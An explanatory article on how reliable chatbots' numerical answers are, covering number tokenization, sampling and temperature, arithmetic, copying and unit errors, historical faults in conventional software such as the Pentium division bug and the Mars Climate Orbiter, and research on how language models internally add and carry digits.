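# How reliable are chatbots' numerical answers? Arithmetic, copying and unit errors compared with conventional software

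## How a chatbot produces a number

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask chatbots to add up bills, convert recipes and compare loans, which they could also do with a calculator, a spreadsheet or a unit converter. Those older tools are conventional software, which follows fixed, written instructions and so gives the same result every time for the same input, although it has faults of its own. A chatbot instead writes its answers with a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it produces the numbers in an answer the same way it produces the words.

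### How text and numbers become tokens

Before a language model processes a question, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into units called tokens and replaces each one with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. Capitalization or a leading space can change the ID, so "red", "Red" and " red" may each get a different one.

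Many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte pair encoding, a statistical procedure described in *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024). It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This works well enough for words, but it splits numbers inconsistently. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), 127 is one token, but 677 and 804 are each split into two.

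Developers have largely moved to regular schemes. Some models use one token per digit, and others use groups of up to three digits, cut from the left. The table draws on Singh and Strouse and on two later papers, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) and *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026).

| Scheme | What happens to 1234567 | Models |
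|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Depends on the vocabulary | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| One digit per token | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma 3; apparently Gemini 2.5 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3; apparently Claude Opus 4.1 |

The two entries marked "apparently" rest on inference. Bie and colleagues, who work at Google, used the companies' token-counting services to count the tokens in numbers of different lengths. For Gemini the count rose by one with every digit, and for Claude by one with every three. The Claude count would be the same if the grouping started from the right, so it is better evidence for groups of three than for their direction. These schemes can also change. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, changed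 its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders have only thin evidence about whether this affected digits. A comparison on a personal blog, *opus 4.7* (2026), found their token counts unchanged.

When a number is cut into three-digit tokens from the left, the value of the first token depends on how many digits follow it. In 123456, the first token, 123, stands for 123,000, but in 1234567 the same token stands for 1,230,000. In general, the first three-digit token of a whole number with d digits is worth its face value times 10^(d−3). Using one token per digit avoids the uneven groups but makes sequences longer, according to the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Commas also change where a number is cut. In the GPT models that Singh and Strouse studied, each comma is a separate token, so 1,234,567 is split into 1, 234 and 567, in line with the thousands. This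 affected how well those models added.

A decimal number can also be split at the point. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, says that the three-digit tokens in Llama 3.1 contain only digits. The model therefore receives a figure such as 226.8 as 226, a point, and 8, and the size of the number depends on the token for the point.

The model looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted to capture how the token is used in text. Dutulescu and colleagues stress that nothing in this process explicitly gives a number's value. They ask how often 153 would have to appear in the training text before a model could distinguish it from 154. They conclude that models often do not "know" what a number represents, which is somewhat overstated. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) surveys work showing that some representation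 of magnitude does form inside large models without anyone building it in, though it is noisy and changes with how the number is written.

### Predicting and choosing the next token

Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that a model at this stage is not especially good at answering questions. Further training on examples and human ratings turns it into an assistant, but it still works by predicting the next token. The model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the tokens so far. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 rounds.

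This loop has no separate routine for multiplying, so any arithmetic the model does uses the same learned machinery that ranks words. The model also writes from left to right, so it must write the leading digits of a sum first, whereas a person adding on paper starts at the right.

Picking the token usually involves chance, and the technical term for this is sampling. A setting, the temperature, controls how much chance. As Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

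p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take an invented case in which the text so far ends in "8 × 28.35 =", the token 226 scores 2 points more than 224, and no other candidate matters. At temperature 1 the right token has a probability of 88% and the wrong one 12%. At 0.5 the split is 98 to 2, and at 2 it is 73 to 27. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the highest score. A second setting, top-P, cuts off the unlikely candidates. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-P of 0.5 leaves only the first two in play.

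Chance affects the output more when several tokens have similar scores than when one scores far above the rest. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) contrasts "The weather today was cold and", which either "overcast" or "grey" could follow, with "2 + 2 =", after which one token is clearly best. In the first case, a random number determines the choice. A calculation such as 4,718 × 36 probably lies somewhere between the two, since hardly any training text will have contained it.

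Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a chatbot as dependable as a calculator, because the top-scoring token can be wrong, and the chatbot would then tend to repeat the same wrong figure. Identical questions can even get different answers at temperature 0, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines. The main reason, in the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. The setting, which was only ever open to developers, is also disappearing. Pozo Ramos reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation.

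### What the model reads, and the product around it

The model's input includes more than the question. Chatbot companies usually put a system prompt before it, a hidden text that, according to a University of Virginia guide, sets the rules for the whole conversation. Earlier questions and answers follow, along with any files or images the user has added. All of this is the context, and the context window is the limit on its length. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A long context can hold thousands of figures, and the one the user means may be next to several similar ones.

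The model's own output also becomes part of the context. Many current models write out extended reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide, these reasoning tokens count as output, though the user may never see them. The model can therefore copy a figure from the question through several lines of reasoning before it reaches the reply.

The ChatGPT and Claude apps are products with a model inside. The model only turns a context into scores for the next token. The product supplies the system prompt, does the sampling, and may offer tools. In Anthropic's release notes, web search and code execution are tools that a given model may or may not accept. With code execution, the model writes a short program, the product runs it on an ordinary computer, and the result is added to the context as more tokens. Conventional software does the calculation, but the model still has to pick the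 right numbers for the program and copy the result into its reply. The same model may therefore handle numbers quite differently in two products, or in one product with a tool switched on or off.

### One conversion in five steps

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to "convert 8 ounces of flour to grams". An ounce is 28.35 grams, to two decimal places, so the answer is 226.8 grams. "About 227" is accurate enough for a cook, since rounding is an error only when it is wrong for the purpose. The chatbot takes five steps to produce the answer, and each can fail in a different way.

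| Step | Correct course | Example of a failure | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the numbers | 8 ounces, to grams | Takes the 6 from the butter in the same recipe | Transcription |
| 2. Choose the operation and factor | Multiply by 28.35 | Divides and gets 0.28, which is 8 grams in ounces | Unit |
| 3. Calculate | 8 × 28.35 = 226.8 | Gets 224.8 | Arithmetic |
| 4. Place the decimal point and unit | 226.8 grams | 22.68 grams, or 226.8 ounces | Power-of-ten, or unit |
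| 5. Write the answer | "226.8 grams" | "228.6 grams" | Transcription |

The second step can also go wrong because "ounce" can mean a fluid ounce, which measures volume, or an ounce of weight, as when flour is weighed on a scale. The model has to infer which is meant from the context, as a person would from the recipe.

These steps are a way of sorting errors. They do not describe what happens inside the model, which may write 226, a point and 8 with no working, completing the last three steps at once. Ni proposes a coarser division, between representing a number faithfully and carrying out a procedure on it faithfully. That separates the first step from the third, but it has no clear place for copying or the choice of unit, which matter as much as the arithmetic in everyday use.

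An early error carries through the later steps. If the model misreads 8 as 3, it can multiply correctly and still report 85.05 grams. Readers often cannot tell from the final figure which step went wrong. For example, 22.68 could come from a misplaced decimal point in the answer, a conversion factor of 2.835, or misreading 8 as 0.8. Small risks also add up across steps. If each step succeeded 99 times in 100, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 95 times in 100. This is only an illustration, because the steps are probably not independent. A long or unusual number makes several of them harder at once.

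### Kinds of error

An arithmetic error is a wrong result from the right numbers and the right operation. A transcription error occurs when the model changes, drops or swaps numbers while copying them, for instance from a bank statement into a table. A unit error is a number given in the wrong unit or converted to the wrong one. A power-of-ten error makes the answer wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A mistake can be both a unit error and a power-of-ten error, such as "226.8 kilograms" instead of "226.8 grams", because a kilogram is 1,000 grams.

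Chatbots also give wrong numerical answers for reasons unrelated to how they handle numbers. If a chatbot takes an ounce to be 30.5 grams and correctly calculates that eight ounces are 244 grams, the error is a wrong fact. If it correctly subtracts last year's tax allowance, the error is an outdated rule. If it works out a loan's monthly payment without the arrangement fee, the error is an omission. A person who typed the same inputs into a calculator would get the same wrong figures, so these errors are little evidence of how well a chatbot handles numbers compared with conventional software. Sometimes the type of error is unclear. A factor of 28.53 may come from a false belief about ounces or from swapping two digits in the correct 28.35, and only the working, if there is any, could show which.

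Any of these can be a silent error, a wrong answer that comes with no warning and looks right, such as "228.6 grams" instead of "226.8 grams".

### Hard mathematics and simple slips

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major theorems. Bie and colleagues list medals at international competitions and new results in research mathematics, and Willison (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in black hole physics. Yet the same kind of system can make mistakes copying a number. Bie and colleagues saw a version of Gemini compute a sum correctly with a short program and then fail to copy the result into its answer.

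This is puzzling mainly because people learn to copy and add numbers before they learn to prove theorems, so they expect a system that can prove theorems to add correctly too. Dutulescu and colleagues argue that in language models, handling numbers is a separate ability that does not come automatically with better reasoning. Part of the explanation may also lie in how people use the systems. A researcher can have a model try a proof many times and discard every attempt that fails a check, while a figure in a chat reply often comes from a single attempt that nobody checks.

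The design of the models does not seem to make such errors unavoidable. Bie and colleagues note that this type of network can in principle add numbers exactly, and they conclude that training has not led the models to a reliable method. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show how much newer models have improved.

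## How conventional software calculates, and how it fails

Calculators have a dependable method of addition, which language models seem to lack, because their designers built it in. The method is much like the one children learn at school. A child adding 4,718 and 3,596 starts at the right, where 8 + 6 = 14, and writes 4 and carries 1. The next column is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, so the child writes 1 and carries 1 again. The last two columns are 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 and 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives 8,314. Each column needs only its own two digits and the incoming carry, so the same rule works for every column, however many there are.

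Computers apply this rule in binary, where every digit, or bit, is 0 or 1. The circuit for one column is a full adder. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) describes it as having three inputs and two outputs, the sum and the carry, which together give the number of inputs that are 1. Three inputs allow only eight cases, so an engineer can check them all. If those eight are right and the columns are wired together properly, the circuit will add any two numbers that fit. Engineers therefore don't need to test every possible pair of 64-bit numbers, which would be infeasible because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them. A language model's success on short sums does not guarantee that it will add longer ones correctly.

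A circuit has a fixed number of columns, but a program can handle longer numbers by working on them in pieces. The mathematician Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, describes calculating to 53 decimal places with code that stores a very large whole number as a list of smaller ones.

Working from right to left is slow because a carry may have to pass through all 64 columns. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains two ways around this. A carry-lookahead adder uses extra circuitry to work out all the carries at once. A carry-save adder sets the carries aside and adds them later. For 368 + 275, it would produce 533 and a separate 110, which add up to 643. Such shortcuts are one source of faults. *Arithmetic Is Hard—To Get Right* (2007), by a developer at the software company Wolfram, makes this point, explaining that the schoolbook procedures are easy but slow and often less accurate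 than they could be, and that the better ones are more complicated.

### Fractions, long numbers and money

Computers can store whole numbers exactly, up to some limit, but not most decimal fractions. The places after a binary point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, so 0.625, which is 1/2 + 1/8, is 0.101 in binary. One tenth runs on forever in binary as 0.000110011001100…, just as one third does in decimal, so the computer has to cut it off somewhere.

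Most computers use floating point, a binary version of scientific notation, which stores a number as a string of significant bits, usually 53, and a power of two. According to *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, part of the documentation for the Python programming language, the nearest storable value to 0.1 is 3602879701896397 / 2^55, or about 0.10000000000000000555. The stored value of 0.2 is also slightly too high. Their sum falls halfway between two storable values, and the computer's rounding rule gives the upper one, 0.30000000000000004. Typing 0.3 gives the lower one, so the program treats 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.3 as different numbers.

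| Input | Exact result | What the software gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2 in Python | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 |
| 2.675 rounded to two decimal places in Python | 2.68 | 2.67 |
| 12345678987654321 typed into Excel | 12345678987654321 | 12345678987654300 |

The second row has the same cause as the first, since the stored value of 2.675 is slightly below 2.675. The third row comes from a limit on how many digits can be stored. Fifty-three bits hold just under 16 decimal digits, and Excel keeps 15 and turns the rest into zeros, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Excel calculation errors*. The last digit of a 16-digit card number typed in as a number would therefore become a zero, without warning.

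These discrepancies are usually harmless. According to Python's documentation, the error is no more than about one part in 2^53 per operation, or roughly one in nine quadrillion. The error can matter much more when large numbers nearly cancel. In one of the documentation's examples, six numbers, some of them above 100 trillion, add up to about 0.0000000000008. Adding them one after another gives −0.005, in which no digit is correct. The same page describes a summing function that keeps track of the lost digits and gets the right answer.

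Programmers can avoid binary fractions when handling money. Python's documentation recommends its decimal module for accounting. The module stores numbers in base ten, so 0.1 and 2.675 are exact. Another common approach is to count in whole cents. Both methods still have to round, for example when $10 is split three ways, but the rounding follows the rules an accountant would expect.

### Conversion factors and unit checks

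A unit converter looks up a factor and multiplies or divides by it. Many of these factors are exact by definition. An inch is 25.4 millimetres and an ounce is 28.349523125 grams, so eight ounces are 226.796185 grams, which a converter may then round to 226.8. The programmer enters the factor once and every later conversion uses it, whereas a language model has to produce the factor each time.

Binary floating point cannot store 25.4 exactly, but a program can store it as the fraction 127/5. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) did this in a program for marking language models' answers, so that rounding during marking could not make a right answer look wrong.

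An exact conversion factor does not help if the program has no record of which unit a number is in. Most programs store a bare 5, and only the programmer knows whether it means metres or seconds. Some languages and libraries, such as F# and the Python library Pint, can attach the unit to the number. One way is to store a power for each basic quantity. A length has length to the power 1 and time to the power 0, while a speed has length to the power 1 and time to the power −1. Multiplying two quantities adds their powers. Adding two quantities is allowed only if all their powers match, so the program rejects 5 metres plus 3 seconds. Pratt built a simple version for an experiment on random calculations, treating the numbers as counts of kumquats and discarding any sum of kumquats and square kumquats.

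Few everyday calculators and spreadsheets do any of this. If one cell holds metres and the next holds seconds, a spreadsheet will add them.

### The Pentium division fault

Conventional software and the chips that run it sometimes get arithmetic wrong. The best-known case is Intel's Pentium processor of 1993, which gave wrong answers to certain divisions.

In long division, each digit of the answer starts as a guess. The Pentium looked up its guesses in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. It could correct a guess that was slightly too high because it allowed negative digits, so 29 could come out as 3 tens minus 1. But five entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for the chip to correct. The worst known case is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, for which a faulty Pentium gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

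Intel blamed a script that left out entries when transferring the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this, based on a reading of the table from the chip under a microscope. The analysis found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. Pratt had already suspected something similar from the errors alone.

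The chip rarely used the five bad entries out of 2,048. About one random division in nine billion went wrong, usually only in the ninth or tenth digit. Intel's engineers noticed the fault in mid-1994, and Nicely found it independently while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. He calculated the reciprocals in two ways on several computers, and in October the results from a Pentium and an older machine disagreed. He had already spent months looking for mistakes in his own program, and had found a fault in another company's software. He then tried the division on other Pentiums, including one on display in an office supply shop, and got the same wrong answer.

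How much this mattered depended on the numbers people were dividing. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the fault once in 27,000 years, whereas IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested it could affect customers every few days. Both figures rest on assumptions about the data. Pratt found that dividing small whole numbers minus a millionth, such as 4.999999, produced an error of at least one part in a million about once in 400 divisions. Such numbers are not especially unusual, since earlier rounding can produce them. Still, Nicely largely agreed with Intel about ordinary users, and *Intel's $475 million error* notes that he seems to be the only person who noticed the fault in actual use.

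Testing missed the error because, as Pratt points out, engineers who believe that a program can never reach certain table entries will not write a test for them. In December 1994 Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. In the corrected version, Intel filled all the unused entries with 2, so a lookup could no longer hit an empty one.

### The Excel 2007 display fault

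In September 2007 a member of an online Excel forum pointed out that Excel 2007 gave 850 × 77.1 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. Excel had calculated the product correctly but displayed it wrongly. Because 77.1 has no exact binary form, the stored product was slightly less than 65,535, and the code that converted stored numbers into digits on the screen mishandled it. *Microsoft Acknowledges Floating Point Bug in Excel 2007* (BetaNews, 2007) quotes Microsoft's David Gainer as saying that doubling the cell gave the correct 131,070. BetaNews tried this and got the same result, although the original cell still displayed 100,000.

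Gainer counted 12 affected values among the roughly 9 × 10^18 that Excel could store, but they lay next to 65,535 and 65,536, whole numbers that an ordinary calculation may well produce. According to a report that the economics blog Econbrowser reproduced, forum members found that the wrong figure shown on screen also carried over into some but not all later calculations.

Earlier versions of Excel did not have the fault, and Microsoft (2007) released a fix in October, within weeks of the first report. An outside programmer worked out how the error arose by disassembling the code, and published the analysis as *Excel2007Bug*.

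The Gemini model that miscopied its own correct sum also went wrong after the calculation, but anyone with Excel 2007 could reproduce Excel's error by multiplying 850 by 77.1.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In the third case, the arithmetic was correct. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars in September 1999. On the way, it occasionally fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing nudged it off course. A ground program called Small Forces calculated the size of these nudges and wrote them to a file. A second program used the file to work out the spacecraft's path.

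According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required the thruster figures in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but Small Forces supplied them in pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the second program underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by that factor. When Small Forces wrote 10 pound-seconds, for example, the second program read 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5. The flywheels also needed slowing 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, which gave the error more chances to build up.

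The planned closest approach to Mars was 226 kilometres above the surface. Later estimates put the actual figure at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not have survived below about 80. Controllers lost contact on 23 September.

The navigators had seen signs of trouble in April, within about a week of starting to use the file. But they could directly measure only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways. NASA also blames poor communication, as the team discussed the discrepancies by email and did not use the formal system for reporting problems. The spacecraft had been calculating the same quantity correctly, in metric units, and sending it to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. They traced the problem to the units on 29 September, six days after the loss.

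A check that only stops people adding metres to seconds would not have caught this mistake, because pound-seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse (force multiplied by time) and so have the same dimensions. The second program could have caught it if the file had included a unit with each number and the program had read that unit. Testing the first program against its specification would also have worked. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) says that neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly.

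### Typing errors and program errors

The orbiter's programs carried out the instructions people had given them, and most wrong answers from a calculator also come from what people enter. Someone who types 28.53 instead of 28.35 will get 228.24 grams for eight ounces, without any warning. In a spreadsheet, a person may also choose the wrong cells or write the wrong formula, and the mistake repeats every time the sheet recalculates. Careful investigators make mistakes too. Nicely once tested his program with the Pentium's division circuit supposedly switched off and still got the error. He later concluded that he had failed to switch it off, and the false result had made the fault harder to trace.

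A fair comparison with a chatbot therefore has to include the errors people make when typing figures into conventional software. Someone who pastes a bill into a chatbot does not have to retype the figures, but the model has to pick them out, copy them and choose the operation.

If the input is right, conventional software is far more accurate than chatbots. The five openly available systems that Atta-Duncan tested got between 0.4% and 3.1% of simple word problems wrong in their standard wording. A word problem involves more than a division, so these rates are not directly comparable with the Pentium's one error in nine billion divisions, but the gap is very large. Nicely estimated that even on a faulty Pentium, a wrong result was 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more likely to come from a software error than from the chip, so the chip's error rate understates how often conventional computing as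 a whole gives wrong results.

Chatbot errors are also less predictable. A faulty Pentium got the same division wrong every time, so anyone could check a machine with a single calculation. Ken Shoemaker, one of the chip's engineers, suggested that the outcry grew so large because customers could see the fault for themselves. Engineers could list the affected cases, and a repair could remove them all. A chatbot may get one sum wrong and a nearly identical one right, and the result may depend on the wording. Atta-Duncan found that restating a quantity in a different unit was enough to change some answers. No list of the affected sums exists, and a developer cannot correct one entry in a table and leave everything else unchanged.

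This contrast holds in general, with several exceptions on the side of conventional software:

- Some early Intel 386 processors made multiplication errors unpredictably, depending on temperature, voltage and speed, according to *Intel's $475 million error*.
- Microsoft's first repair for a fault in Excel 97 was too narrow, and it had to issue another, as Office Watch recalls.
- A security update for Excel 2003 introduced a calculation error of its own, which affected sheets that used a live data feed, as Nagel (2008), in *Excel Patch Causing Calculation Errors*, reported.

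So a repair can fail or cause new problems. An error can also go unnoticed even when it occurs repeatedly. The orbiter's figures were wrong by the same factor for months, and all of these faults produced errors without warning, which people found only by comparing the result with another one.

### Why a chatbot's answer can change at temperature 0

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, which removes chance from the choice of token. The underlying cause is floating-point arithmetic.

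A model computes its scores by adding up many small products, and in floating point the order of addition can change the total. A forum summary of the work by Thinking Machines gives an extreme example, in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Inside a model the differences are much smaller, perhaps in the last digits of a score. They matter when two tokens are almost tied for the top score, because a tiny change can put the other one ahead. The model then generates the rest of its answer from a different text.

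In the passages that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines argues that the order changes mainly because the batch size changes. The software may split up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how busy the service is. Many people assumed that the cause was parallel processors finishing at unpredictable moments, but Thinking Machines says that a typical run of a model contains no step that depends on which processor finishes first.

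Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests. After its engineers rewrote the calculations to run in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. Companies could therefore remove this kind of variation by changing how they run their models. That would make a chatbot's answers repeatable and its mistakes easier to study, but it would not make the answers more accurate.

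Atta-Duncan tested repeatability by sending ten prompts again at temperature 0 to each of the five systems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeated every answer exactly. Mistral Small 4 repeated nine and changed the tenth from 33.79 to 33.7925. Batching is not an obvious explanation, because the main experiment sent only one request at a time, and Atta-Duncan does not offer another. The first answer is the second rounded to two decimal places. The difference would not matter for a price, but a program that compares answers exactly would treat them as different. Ten prompts are too few to show how often this happens, because a system that changed one answer in 20 would still repeat all ten about 60% of the time.

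## How language models add and multiply, and where they slip

A language model has no built-in adder, yet even small models get most short sums right. Researchers have studied the internal workings of several models to find out how. This requires developers to publish a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so most of the findings come from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and few from the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

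### What happens inside the model

A model passes text through several dozen layers. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, which starts as the embedding, and each layer adds something to that list. A layer's attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. The rest of the layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the list and adds its own contribution, which is larger when the response is stronger. When the model continues "226 − 68 =", attention heads copy information about 226 and 68 to the position of the equals sign, and neurons in the later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers.

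To find out which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, researchers run it on two calculations, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, testing all four basic operations on numbers short enough to fit in one token. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, accounted for most of the arithmetic.

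Most of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by 5. For 226 − 68, many rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they usually give it the highest score, though no single rule is enough. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the calculations that the rule covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Other rules still raised the score of the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling to zero.

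They also examined why the method fails. When the model got a calculation wrong, the matching neurons had raised the score of the right answer by slightly less than when it got one right. They had suspected that the model lacked rules for the calculations it got wrong, but those had more matching neurons on average. A small difference in scores can decide the answer, which may help explain why a model can get one sum right and a very similar one wrong.

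Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers, using all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Part of a number's representation grows steadily with its size. The rest works like four clock hands that go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Combining steady growth with circular motion gives a helix, or coil. Adding two numbers amounts to adding the angles of their clock hands.

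To add 36 and 47 on the clock that goes round every 10 numbers, the model adds their angles. Each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 47 is at 252. The sum is 468 degrees, or 108 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 83. On the clock that goes round every 100 numbers, 82, 83 and 84 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could make the model confuse them. The clock for 10 separates them by 36 degrees but cannot distinguish 83 from 73, so the model needs both clocks.

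To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal values for a number with values calculated from the helix formula. The calculated values boosted the right answer about 86% as much as the original values did. However, the researchers could not find the step that combines the two numbers' angles into the angle of the sum. The helix also explained less of what happened in division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. It explained less of Llama's addition than of the other two models'.

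Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Olmo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B and found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the values of the units group with those from 261 + 512 (773). The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were only 15% to 34%, so the separation is far from complete. It is still surprising in the Llama models, because they write a three-digit answer as a single token and so have no obvious need to treat its digits separately.

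These findings are partly compatible. In a small follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues found that the units group included a neuron for even results and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999, so at least some rules of thumb may be parts of the digit groups. They also cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in which Lindsey and colleagues found one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its exact last digit.

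This process differs from the schoolbook method because the carry is missing. The main swap experiment used only sums without carries, but Baeumel and colleagues also swapped in the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The last digit of 578 tended to change to 2 as expected, but the model favoured 572 much more than 582, the answer with the carry added. Apparently, the units neurons determine only the units digit, and some other part of the model handles the carry.

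### Why carries are hard from left to right

A model that writes one digit per token starts with the leftmost digit, so it has to account for any carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

The first digit of a sum is sometimes easy to work out. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry 1 to the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, which carries 1 to the tens and turns the 9 into 10. That carries 1 to the hundreds, and the answer is 402. A model that uses only the tens digits to work out the carry cannot determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

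Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one column ahead when adding. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. The first two write one digit at a time, and for these they trained probes, which are simple programs that try to read a quantity from a model's internal values. While the model was producing the hundreds digit, the probes identified the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Both models also had trouble with the first digit only in sums whose tens digits add up to 9, including sums with no carry, such as 256 + 142.

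A model that looked only one column ahead, and guessed when the carry was in doubt, would get the first digit right about 95% of the time. The carry is in doubt only when the two digits in the next column add up to 9. Ten of the 100 possible pairs do, so the model would have to guess in about one random sum in ten, and about half its guesses would be right. The researchers calculated 97.4% instead because they treated all 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18, as equally common. Gemma scored 97.1%, or 98.0% with an example in the prompt, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Gemma scored above 95% both times, so it probably takes some account of the units as well.

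Longer lists of numbers, such as the prices on a receipt, are harder for the models to add. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, and for nine of the 37 possible column totals it depends on the column to the right. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units. All three models, including Llama, which can write a three-digit answer all at once, became much less accurate as the number of three-digit numbers rose from two to 11.

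Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more precise account of how carries fail. They studied a newer model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model does not store the carry as a whole number. It estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, from all the columns to the right:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 293, it is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40, and the carry is again 1. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, the first sum is much riskier, because an error of just over 0.02 in the wrong direction turns the carry into 0.

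The errors fitted this pattern fairly well. They were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The best fit, which explained 80% of the variation in the error rate, put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05. With that much noise, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about a third of the time but would almost never miss the one in 147 + 293. These rates are only illustrative, since the noise estimate comes from a much harder task.

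Another test suggested that the carry was the weak part. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column sums and the carry from inside the model, then calculated each digit from the two. They got 96.0% of digits right when they combined the probe's column sums with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined the probe's carry with the true column sums.

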